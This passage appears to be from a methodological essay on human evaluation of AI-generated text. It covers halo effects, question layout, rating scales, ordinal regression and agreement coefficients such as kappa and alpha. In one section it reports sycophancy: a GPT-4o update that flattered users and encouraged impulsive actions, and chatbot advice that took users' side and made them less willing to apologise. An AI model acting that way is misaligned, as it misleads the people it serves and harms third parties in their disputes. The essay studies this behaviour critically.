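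Experts mostly agreed when they rated the same quality. Their scores correlated at 0.69 to 0.81 for coherence, 0.68 to 0.79 for consistency and 0.72 to 0.79 for relevance, but only 0.40 to 0.63 for fluency. A single expert's scores for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as strongly as two experts' scores for either quality. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the coherence and relevance ratings may have measured the same underlying characteristic.

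The published table also allows the subtraction described above. One expert's coherence scores correlated with another's relevance scores at 0.65 on average, compared with 0.67 when both scores came from the same expert. This small difference gives little evidence of a halo effect specific to each expert. Either the experts shared an impression of each system, or the systems that chose the right content also organised it well.

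The fluency scores look worse. Expert 1's fluency ranking should have matched the other two experts' fluency rankings best, but it matched their relevance rankings better (0.74 and 0.72, against 0.53 and 0.63 for fluency). With only 17 systems, a gap of a few hundredths means nothing, but these gaps are larger.

In a confirmatory factor analysis, a model with four separate factors fitted the experts' scores well, which gave some support to the original scheme. However, the coherence and relevance factors correlated at 0.86.

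Many evaluations report fluency, coherence and relevance in separate columns, so readers may count a lead in all three as three wins. Judging by the SummEval figures, leading in both coherence and relevance is closer to one win than two, and it isn't clear what a lead in fluency means. Authors could publish the correlations between their columns so that readers can judge this. Xiao and colleagues also recommend checking whether the test texts can separate the qualities. A set of summaries would need some that are well organised but miss the point, and some that are relevant but jumbled.

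### Newer tests, mostly of model raters

The summaries in SummEval come from systems that are now very old, and newer studies of halo tend to examine *model raters*, language models that judge text in place of people. In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) go further than comparing correlations between qualities by sorting texts according to how far the human score for one quality differs from the human scores for the others. If the other qualities influence a model rater's score, that score should agree less with the human score on texts where the human scores differ more.

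For the consistency of SummEval summaries, agreement fell by 0.12 to 0.22 with three models that wrote a short analysis before giving a score. It fell by only 0.05 to 0.06, which was not statistically significant, with a method that splits a summary into small factual claims and checks each against the article. Li and Chaturvedi found significant drops in most of their settings, across four kinds of text. But their test treats human scores as the truth, and some of those are the same SummEval scores in which experts barely separated coherence from relevance.

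People may be no better than models at judging each quality separately. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 model raters with trained human raters on student essays, following a plan fixed before the data came in. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so Sunkavalli removed the part of each score explained by the essay's overall standing and the rater's severity, then measured halo as how far the remaining parts moved together across qualities. The planned comparison, between models' scores for Portuguese essays and people's scores for English ones, suggested that the models had at least as much halo as people. On the same essays and rubric, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

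*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a study of AI-written feedback for students, reports that people's scores for several qualities rose and fell together, while a model rater's scores were nearly uncorrelated for most pairs of qualities. The model may have separated the qualities well, but random scores would also be uncorrelated, so interpreting the correlations requires evidence that each score is accurate.

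Detailed scores can be less informative than a single overall score. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) examined ratings of writing by second-language learners. One human rater's overall scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.76 with the average scores for complexity, logicality and willingness, while the same rater's direct scores for those qualities correlated at 0.70 to 0.74. A researcher who looked only at the second set of correlations would have judged the detailed scores satisfactory, although they added nothing to a general impression.

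Asking narrower questions one at a time seems to reduce halo. In Sunkavalli's test, halo fell by half when the model rater scored each quality in a separate request. A study with human raters could similarly have them score one quality for all the texts before starting the next, or assign each quality to different raters. Neither approach would remove halo from an impression that a text makes on every rater.

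### Mismatched and overconfident answers

Researchers can find out what produces a shared impression by changing a text, or what surrounds it, and seeing which scores change. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, did this with news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5.

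Hosking and colleagues deliberately placed some model outputs beneath prompts they had not been written for. A summary of the wrong article should score lower than the model's other summaries for relevance, but not for factual accuracy, because raters were instructed to judge whether statements were true regardless of the prompt. Yet raters marked the mismatched texts down for factual errors and self-contradiction. The researchers suspect that raters quickly decided a response was bad and then expected to find other faults in it.

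This is more direct evidence of a halo effect than a correlation would be. But raters may instead have ignored the instruction and checked each summary against the article next to it, which didn't support the summary's claims. That wouldn't explain why they saw more self-contradiction, which doesn't depend on the article.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language, and collected crowdworker ratings of 1,500 outputs. They also checked 300 outputs carefully themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive texts. In cautious texts, the researchers found fewer factual errors than in the models' ordinary output, but the crowdworkers reported more.

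Anyone who used the crowdworkers' marks to choose the more accurate style would therefore have chosen wrongly. But the experiment did not isolate tone perfectly, because the cautious texts were also shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. The researchers did the expert check themselves and describe it as not strictly unbiased. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex texts.

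Ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and at 0.53 with ratings of complexity. The correlations don't show whether assertiveness makes answers seem better or better answers sound more assertive. In the first experiment, a factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal did. People can recognize a refusal immediately, but checking a fact takes effort.

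Length is difficult to study for a similar reason. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed the preference to a wordy, chatty style. But a longer answer usually contains more information, which a reader may reasonably want. To show that length or layout alone affects the rating, an experimenter would have to pad an answer without adding information, or reformat it without changing a word.

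Changing a text's style doesn't always change its scores. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 804 people advice about a quarrel in either a warm, friendly style or a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant effect on rated quality. In a companion experiment with 801 people, the same replies scored 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale when the label led participants to believe that a person had written them.

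Hosking and colleagues used models that are long out of date, such as Llama 2 and Falcon. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) looked for a related weakness in ratings of a recent model, GPT-5.6. They collected 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, and had the model answer each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. They defined nine behaviours with a clinical psychologist and used factor analysis to sort them into three groups: soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's account of what happened and who was to blame.

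The friend and therapist roles both soothed more than the default did. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. Ordinary raters found the versions similarly helpful and desirable. When Chi and colleagues asked these raters directly about endorsement, the majority answer was correct in only 60% of the cases where two clinically trained raters had both identified it. The majority answer was also wrong in 14% of the cases where there was no endorsement.

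Soothing and endorsing were almost unrelated across the replies (factor correlation 0.04), so a comforting reply might or might not take the user's side. A helpfulness rating that mainly reflects comfort will miss whether it does. Chi and colleagues studied only the first reply in what might have become a long conversation and did not follow the people who wrote the posts, so their data can't show whether endorsement made anyone's situation worse.

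### Ratings that point away from the outcome

Predicting outcomes is the hardest test of a rating because raters, experts and researchers may all agree that a reply is helpful, and the person who follows it may still end up worse off. The test is also slow and expensive, as in the trial of letters to smokers that Reiter describes.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, or too ready to agree with users and flatter them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main signal that had been keeping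 sycophancy in check.

Most of the checks before release had gone well. OpenAI ran its standard tests and then gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the new version because of the users' response. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI started to restore the previous version.

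In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This supports the idea that ratings from a brief trial can mislead, but it is a company's account of its own mistake, without figures, and the thumbs data were only one of several suspected causes. User feedback also helped OpenAI spot the problem after the release. A small group's early reactions did not predict how the model would behave with everyone.

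Cheng and colleagues directly tested the gap between ratings and consequences in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. The two experiments on style and labels used four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum's readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and GPT-4o had disagreed. Each participant imagined being the poster and read a reply that either defended or criticised their behaviour.

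In the third experiment in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot's hidden instructions, which the preprint gives, told it to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Participants in all three experiments then rated the quality of the advice, how right they had been, and how willing they were to repair the relationship. Three statements measured willingness to repair the relationship, including "I should apologize for what happened".

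The table shows how the scores of people who received sycophantic advice differed from those of people who received critical advice, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the advice | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, two styles | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, two labels | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
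| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

A developer who compared the two kinds of advice by their average quality ratings would have chosen the sycophantic advice every time, and users would have been less willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among participants who had read critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic advice. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI system did not significantly change its influence on participants.

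The comparison has limits, some of which Cheng and colleagues point out. The experiments had no neutral condition, so the results cannot show how much of the difference came from the praise and how much from the criticism. All participants were in the United States, and apart from the letters, the experiments measured what people said they would do. It is also debatable whether less willingness to apologise is a bad outcome. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think it is, but the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

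### When liking is the point

A chatbot developer might reply that they wanted to know which advice people liked, and the ratings measured that. For some texts, measuring what people like is enough. If readers enjoy one bedtime story more than another, they probably haven't missed some hidden quality. Even with advice, an adult who has just had an argument may want sympathy rather than a judgment about who was right, and it isn't obvious that a researcher should overrule that wish.

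The ratings Cheng and colleagues collected measure liking reasonably well. In both the first experiment and the live chat, people who received sycophantic advice rated it higher and were 13% more willing to use the same adviser again. This is some convergent evidence, although people reported their ratings and their willingness in the same sitting, and the researchers didn't check whether they came back.

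A claim about liking still needs evidence. People can tire of something they liked at first, and the GPT-4o testers' early approval poorly predicted how a much larger public would react. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* adds that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. An average rating can be high even when a large minority dislikes the result.

Measuring liking also leaves out anyone who doesn't do the rating. In the experiments on quarrels, only the person who asked for advice rated the adviser, although the other person in the quarrel was less likely to receive an apology after sycophantic advice.

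## Question wording, response scales and order

A rater goes through several steps between reading a reply and choosing a 4 on a five-point scale, and errors can occur at each one. Survey methodologists usually identify four steps, which Eckman and colleagues apply to labelling. In *comprehension*, raters work out what the question and its answer options mean. In *retrieval*, they search their memory for relevant information. In *integration*, they form a judgement from it, and in *mapping*, they fit that judgement to one of the options. They can also return to an earlier step, for example if the options make them reinterpret the question.

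### Four steps to a score

Raters may misunderstand the words in a question. For example, when asked "How empathetic is this reply?" about a chatbot's response to someone whose dog has died, a rater may take "empathetic" to mean friendly. Popp, Keck and colleagues saw similar confusion in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, where 20 people judged answers that language models had written from an intranet page. Many participants didn't know at first whether to check each answer against the page or judge how well it answered the question. In interviews afterwards, 45% said they had found it hard to decide whether a text was honest, partly because honesty seemed to depend on the author's intentions.

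Small changes in wording can also affect answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the example of a survey question about cigarette advertisements on television. People answer differently depending on whether the question is about "forbidding" or "allowing" the advertisements.

At the retrieval step, the rater has to remember the details of the message and any definition of empathy in the instructions. Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that survey respondents tend to skip instructions and rarely click on definitions, especially when they think they already understand the term. Most people think they know what empathy is, so a careful definition behind a link may have little effect. Eckman and colleagues recommend putting definitions in the question itself.

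Integration is difficult when a reply has mixed qualities. If the chatbot describes the person's grief accurately and then recommends a dog breeder, the rater has to weigh one against the other, but may go by a first impression instead, which produces a halo effect. Few people already have an opinion of a reply they have just read. They form one when asked, so the layout of the page and whatever came before can influence it. Some may give a non-attitude, an answer with no real opinion behind it.

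Two raters with the same opinion may choose different numbers when they map it onto a scale. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, cite research on recommender systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when they re-rated an item soon afterwards. Other studies found that ratings at the ends of a scale were more stable than ratings in the middle. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports interviews with five people who had compared scientific texts with a language model's paraphrases of them, and who were less confident about the middle of the scale.

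### Shortcuts and context effects

Going through all four steps for every reply is tiring, so raters may resort to *satisficing*, which means giving an answer that is good enough to move on without the effort the question calls for. A satisficing rater might judge a long reply by its opening paragraph or choose the first option that seems reasonable. *Acquiescence* is a tendency to answer "yes" or "agree" whatever the question. *Straightlining* means choosing the same position for every question in a grid.

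A rater who ticks 4 for empathy, fluency and helpfulness without thinking produces the same data as one with a strong halo effect, and both can raise Cronbach's alpha. Some survey respondents learn that a "yes" leads to follow-up questions and start answering "no". Raters might similarly leave factual errors unmarked if they have to write an explanation for each one.

Earlier texts can change how people see later ones. In a *contrast effect*, the later text seems more different from the earlier ones than it is, so a fairly warm reply might seem cold after three very warm ones. In an *assimilation effect*, the later text seems more similar to the earlier ones than it is, so a careful reply might seem careless after a careless one. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* reports a likely contrast effect. A rater noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended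 to rate the next ones less subjective than they otherwise might have.

Tasks that people do before rating can also affect their ratings. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), people who completed a reflection exercise first gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for those who did not.

### Five versions of one screen

Kern and colleagues tested whether the layout of the questions changed the answers. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific to rate 3,000 tweets from an older collection. The raters marked whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. They all read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each rater to one of five versions of the screen. Each person judged up to 50 tweets, and three people judged each tweet in each version.

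| Version | How raters gave the two labels | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both on one screen, marking all that applied | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | On two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | On two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

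The shares of labels marking offensive language and hate speech each varied by about seven percentage points between versions. Version A produced the lowest shares of both. Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

Satisficing could explain the low figures, because people who can mark several options on one screen often stop after the first reasonable one. Eckman and colleagues therefore prefer separate questions. But separate yes-or-no questions can encourage acquiescence, which would make the figures for the other versions too high. The experiment can't settle this because nobody knows the correct labels.

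The order of the two questions had a larger effect in an earlier experiment, which Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022) describe in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*. It used 20 tweets and 1,007 raters. The raters marked 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it came second. The corresponding difference between versions B and C was 1.4 points, so a researcher can't use the size of an order effect in one study to correct another.

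Kern and colleagues also trained separate models on the labels from each version, using BERT, a language model often adapted to classify text, and tested them on 750 other tweets with labels from all five versions. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. The model trained on version A's labels did worst on offensive language. It might have been at a disadvantage because most of the test labels came from other versions, but it also did worst on version A's own test labels. The differences are small, and higher accuracy here only means that a model predicted other raters' labels better.

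### The fiftieth tweet

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied whether a tweet's position in a batch affected its labels. Raters became slightly less likely to label tweets as hate speech or offensive language as they went on. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive.

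Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as a cause but could not test this. They randomized the order of tweets within each batch, but every rater of a batch saw the same order. With 60 batches, only 60 different tweets appeared in fiftieth place, and those may have been slightly milder by chance. The fixed order also kept them from checking for contrast effects, because each tweet always followed the same one. A new random order for each rater would have avoided both problems.

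### From tweets to generated replies

People wrote all of these tweets, and raters gave them yes-or-no labels. The lesson about layout should also apply to scores for generated replies if raters form their opinions on the spot and try to save effort (satisficing). Both seem likely, and satisficing may be worse because a long reply takes more effort to read than a tweet. The effects are much less likely to be the same size. Their size probably depends on how many texts are borderline, and replies from one model can be so alike that contrast effects shrink and raters get more bored.

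Experiments suggest that many judgements of generated text are unstable enough for layout to affect them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of replies again after three days. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when they had first called one reply only "slightly better". *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences.

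Changing the scale can change the results. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had people score the same model replies from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with about a week between sessions and otherwise identical procedures. People and model raters agreed most closely on the 0-to-5 scale. For model raters alone, *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that changing the scale moved about 20% of texts into a different category. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found large shifts, also for model raters, after rewording a question without changing its meaning.

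Less is known about whether people favour the text on the left or the right. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, tested model raters for this *position bias* but not people, who might remember a pair if they saw it again in reverse order. Researchers could avoid this by showing each order to a different half of the raters, so that nobody sees a pair twice.

### Ways of recording a judgement

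Popp and colleagues compared four response formats. They chose the best and worst answers from each of four language models and had five people judge the eight texts with each format. The table shows the average time per person and the estimated cost of a study large enough to tell the eight texts apart. The number of judgements follows from the design.

| Format | Judgements per rater | Minutes | Estimated cost of a full study |
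|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 80 | 26 | €69 |
| Yes-or-no agreement | 80 | 33 | €1,044 |
| Best and worst of four | 28 sets | 38 | €1,170 |
| Pairwise choice | 280 | 61 | €2,297 |

The cost estimates are unreliable because they are based on only five people per format. From this small sample, Popp and colleagues calculated that ratings would need 13 raters and each of the other formats more than 150, which is the main reason ratings look cheap. The times are more informative, but the best-worst group judged only two qualities, while the others judged ten. GPT-4 came first and Mistral last with every format, but the order of the two models between them changed.

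A *labelled rating scale* gives each text its own score, so researchers can add a new system later without repeating the old comparisons, but raters may disagree about what the labels mean. In *GENIE*, Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) tested how stable such scores are from day to day. Three people judged a model's answers to each of 360 questions, and this was repeated on three different weekdays. A five-point agreement scale and a yes-or-no question both gave broadly stable results, with the five-point scale slightly ahead. This is encouraging for factual questions, but ratings of empathy may be less stable because raters may find it harder to judge than correctness.

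A *slider*, usually running from 0 to 100, allows finer distinctions than five options. Its main weakness is that people use different parts of it. One rater may score everything between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) point out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. WMT, an annual machine translation competition, adopted 0-to-100 scores in 2017 after a trial produced rankings close to those from its earlier comparisons. Even with finer scores, small differences take many ratings to detect. Gehrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a one-point difference on WMT's 100-point scale takes 10,000 perfect judgements.

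In *magnitude estimation*, raters score each text relative to a reference text. If the reference counts as 100, a reply that seems twice as empathetic scores 200. The shared reference gives raters the same starting point, and their scores are ratios instead of categories. But the results depend on which text the researcher picks as the reference, and raters have to remember it throughout. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think the method only partly solves the problem of raters using different ranges, because one arbitrary reference does not fix both ends of the scale.

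With *pairwise choice*, raters don't have to decide what a score of 4 means. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a 2007 translation study in which people worked faster and agreed more when they ranked texts than when they rated them. However, the choices show only which text is better, so a system that usually wins narrowly and sometimes fails badly can rank above a safer one.

The number of possible pairs also grows quickly. Eight texts make 28 pairs, and three of Popp and colleagues' five raters found comparing them tedious or exhausting. Some began to skim. By my arithmetic—

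the table's own figures give about 13 seconds per pairwise choice and 20 seconds per rating, so each choice was quicker but raters had to make three and a half times as many. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares all 15 pairs among six answers to each of 650 questions. It estimates that repeating its checks with human experts would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days.

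In *best-worst choice*, raters see several texts, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. With four texts, those two picks give the order of every pair except the middle two. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used this format so that its 20 raters did not have to fully rank four replies to each of 50 prompts. Raters must still choose when all four texts are much alike, and they have to remember four texts at once. In Popp and colleagues' study, participants who used best-worst choice complained less about repetition than those who compared pairs, but found it hard to choose. Their judgements of comprehensibility also did not correlate strongly with those from the other formats.

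### The dispute over averages

A five-point scale is *ordinal*, meaning its options are ordered but the distances between them may differ. A rater might move easily from 3 to 4 but save 5 for something exceptional. Averaging the ratings treats every step as equal, and most researchers do it without comment. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a review in which 68 of 85 papers on generated text analysed such scores as if the steps were equal.

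Raters who agree and raters who disagree can also produce the same mean. Reply 3 in the invented study received scores of 4, 5 and 3, with a mean of 4.00. Scores of 4, 4 and 4 would have the same mean, and so would 5, 5 and 2, even though one rater thinks the reply is poor. If the step from 4 to 5 is twice as large as the others, a 5 should count as 6, which raises the mean for 5, 5 and 2 to 4.67 but leaves the mean for three 4s at 4.00.

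Every rater scored all of system A's replies above all of system B's, so A stays ahead however the scale's steps are spaced, as long as their order is the same. The spacing matters most when two systems' scores are close or have different spreads.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that average ratings can put systems in the wrong order even if raters see the steps on the scale as equal. They assume that a rater has an exact opinion of each text between 0 and 5 and rounds it up to a whole number. Suppose a rater values three of system X's replies at 3.0 each, and three of system Y's at 2.1, 3.1 and 3.1. The rater's true average is higher for X, at 3.00 against 2.77. After rounding up, X's scores are 3, 3 and 3, but Y's are 3, 4 and 4, so Y appears better, at 3.67 against 3.00. Rounding can reverse the order only when the true averages are less than one point apart, as they often are when researchers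 compare good systems.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking raters about systems instead of texts. In their test, 90 crowdworkers each read five stories from each of four sizes of GPT-3 and five by human writers. The crowdworkers rated the stories from 1 to 5 and also estimated the probability that one system was a better writer than another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected them to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and to see no difference between human stories and the largest model's. The probability estimates matched all five expectations, whereas the average ratings matched only two.

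The test is weaker evidence against averaging than this suggests. The average ratings favoured each larger model over the next smaller one, but two of those differences were not statistically significant. The expected tie between human stories and the largest model came from earlier research, and these raters may really have preferred the model. The new method changed both what people judged and how they answered, so the experiment can't show that averaging caused the difference. The researchers also averaged the new method's estimated chances across raters.

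*Ordinal regression* avoids treating the steps as equal. It assumes that each rater has an underlying opinion on a continuous scale, and that four cutpoints divide this scale into the five options. If opinions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then

P(score = k) = Φ(τₖ − βx) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − βx),

where τₖ is the cutpoint between options k and k + 1, and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z. The lowest option has no lower cutpoint and the highest has no upper one. To compare the two invented systems, let x be 1 for system A and 0 for system B. Then β is A's lead on the underlying scale, in standard deviations.

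Suppose the cutpoints are −1.2, 0.4, 1.5 and 2.2. System B would receive a 1 about 12% of the time and a 5 about 1% of the time. If β is 1, system A would receive a 1 about 1% of the time and a 5 about 12% of the time. An analyst would instead estimate the cutpoints and β together from the observed scores. The 18 invented scores are too few and too clear-cut for this. None of A's scores is below 3 and none of B's is above 3, so the fit keeps improving as β grows, and there is no finite best estimate.

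Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, add terms for individual raters and texts to the formula. They simulated comparisons between two systems, basing the cutpoints and the variation on real evaluations of generated text. Ordinal regression detected true differences more often than a standard linear model, and needed about 50 texts to do as well as the linear model with 100. But the simulated scores came from an ordinal model, which gave ordinal regression an advantage.

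Liddell and Kruschke (2018) showed in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced can produce false differences, hide real ones and even reverse the order of two groups. Many researchers still defend averaging these scores. Jones (2021) notes that linear models often lose little when a scale has five or more options, but also cites newer work that found serious errors. According to Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, researchers disagree mostly about totals from scales with several items and largely agree that answers to a single item need an ordinal method. Averaging is therefore hardest to justify for the usual single question about empathy.

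Syiem and Velloso reanalysed a study of people learning to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality. The original analysis of average scores showed no significant differences on any of nine workload questions. When they used ordinal regression instead, two groups differed significantly in physical demand and stress. The choice of method can change a conclusion, but the new conclusion may not be right. Syiem and Velloso made 27 comparisons, apparently without correcting for the number, and one or two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

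Ordinal regression assumes that an underlying opinion exists. Its basic form also assumes that opinions vary equally for every system and that all raters share the same cutpoints. Analysts can relax some of these assumptions with enough data. A sensible minimum is to publish the number of raters who chose each option, which takes little space and lets readers see whether raters disagreed.

### Finding faults before and during a study

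In a *cognitive interview*, a researcher asks a few people to explain how they understand a question and reach an answer. Popp and colleagues had already tested their questionnaires several times, but their interviews showed that participants still confused overlapping qualities such as readability and fluency. Participants readily explained their difficulties in conversation but seldom used the comment boxes without a reminder. A researcher studying empathy could ask raters why they gave a score of 3 and learn whether they were judging warmth, advice or grammar.

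A *pilot* runs the whole procedure with a small group and can reveal problems that interviews miss, such as long completion times. Elangovan and colleagues describe a three-stage version for labelling. Workers first look for ambiguous cases, the researchers add some of those cases to the instructions as examples, and the main work then begins. Better instructions seem to help. Howcroft and Rieser report that raters agreed more about restaurant descriptions in a repeat study with more detailed instructions. However, raters sometimes rely too heavily on examples.

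*Random order* prevents one sequence from affecting every rater in the same way, but it doesn't remove order effects. The Estonian raters each saw the texts in a different random order, so contrast effects may have added to their disagreements. Elangovan and colleagues also recommend shuffling which system appears on each side of a pair, so that raters can't learn to recognise a system by its position.

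Researchers disagree about offering a "don't know" option. Some worry that it gives raters an easy way to satisfice, while others think that forcing an answer produces meaningless data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites survey research in which adding the option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. This may not hold for labelling, since Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which fewer than 3% of labellers chose "don't know" and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same. In another study, labellers marked more cases as uncertain in some kinds of text, and a model trained on the labels performed poorly on the same kinds. The option therefore seems worth including, at least in a pilot.

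*Attention checks* are questions with a known answer. Khashabi and colleagues added them after some raters began well and then chose answers arbitrarily, a change that an entry test would not have caught. Their checks included correct reference answers and answers to other questions, so the wrong answers looked plausible at a glance. In an evaluation of machine translation, the checks helped them find and remove five careless raters out of 88. That is a small share, but in earlier work such raters had completed up to half of the tasks.

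One or two checks are not enough to catch careless raters. In Khashabi and colleagues' simulations, the methods that never flagged a careful rater caught at most 32% of careless ones after one to four checks. With 15 or more checks, every method caught at least 87%. To check raters who are judging empathy, a researcher could place a warm reply under the wrong message, which someone who had read both would notice. Excluding people also changes the data, so readers need to know the rules for exclusion. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of its 972 original judgements for incomplete answers, failed checks or other unusual behaviour.

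Researchers can use time on task to identify people who answer too quickly to have read the text. In surveys, prompting these people to slow down has worked without making them quit. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) collected much more detail, recording where people looked and pointed about ten times a second while they judged model replies. Such detailed records raise privacy concerns, and time alone reveals little about how someone reached a judgement. In *Activating the Annotator*, the reflection exercise raised harm ratings, but the two groups spent a similar time on each text, about 198 and 210 seconds.

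## Measuring agreement between raters

In the invented study, Rater 3 always scores a reply one point lower than Rater 1, so their scores never match but correlate perfectly. Whether the two raters agree depends on how a researcher defines agreement, and published figures are based on several definitions.

*Exact agreement* is the share of texts to which two raters give the same score. *Chance-corrected agreement* adjusts for the matches expected by chance. *Consistency* means that raters put texts in the same order, or the same distances apart, even if one rater is stricter. *Stability* is a rater's agreement with their own earlier scores. The table shows the first three for each pair of raters, but not stability, because no rater scored the six replies twice.

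| Raters | Same score | Within one point | Correlation | Cohen's kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | −0.29 | 0.65 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.90 | −0.03 | 0.62 |

Many researchers have not reported how well their raters agreed. In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) examined 135 papers that included human evaluation, published at text-generation conferences between 2008 and 2018. Only 24 reported an agreement figure, and nine of those used a coefficient that didn't suit their data.

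### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa compares the observed share of exact matches, pₒ, with the share expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Multiplying the two raters' shares for each score and adding the results gives pₑ, the agreement expected by chance. Raters 1 and 2 match on four of the six replies, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.67. If each had assigned their own six scores at random, they would have matched 22% of the time on average, so pₑ is 0.22. Kappa is therefore (0.67 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

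Kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5, which is why Raters 1 and 3 do so badly. *Weighted kappa* gives larger differences a larger penalty:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance).

The table uses quadratic weights, so the penalty for a disagreement is the squared difference between the two scores. For Raters 1 and 3, the penalty averages 1, compared with 2.83 expected by chance, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.65. With linear weights, where the penalty is the absolute difference, the same scores give 0.25, so a weighted kappa means little unless the author names the weights.

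Krippendorff's alpha extends this approach to any number of raters:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same text, and Dₑ is the average disagreement across all pairs of scores, regardless of text. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared differences, the three invented raters' scores give a Dₒ of 0.89, a Dₑ of 2.88 and an alpha of 0.69. If every difference counts as complete disagreement, alpha falls to 0.11.

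For two raters and unordered categories, alpha is close but not identical to Cohen's kappa, because alpha pools the two raters' scores to calculate chance agreement, while kappa keeps each rater's distribution separate. For Raters 1 and 3, alpha is −0.22 and kappa is −0.29. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these coefficients, describes the two as equivalent for such data.

### The intraclass correlation

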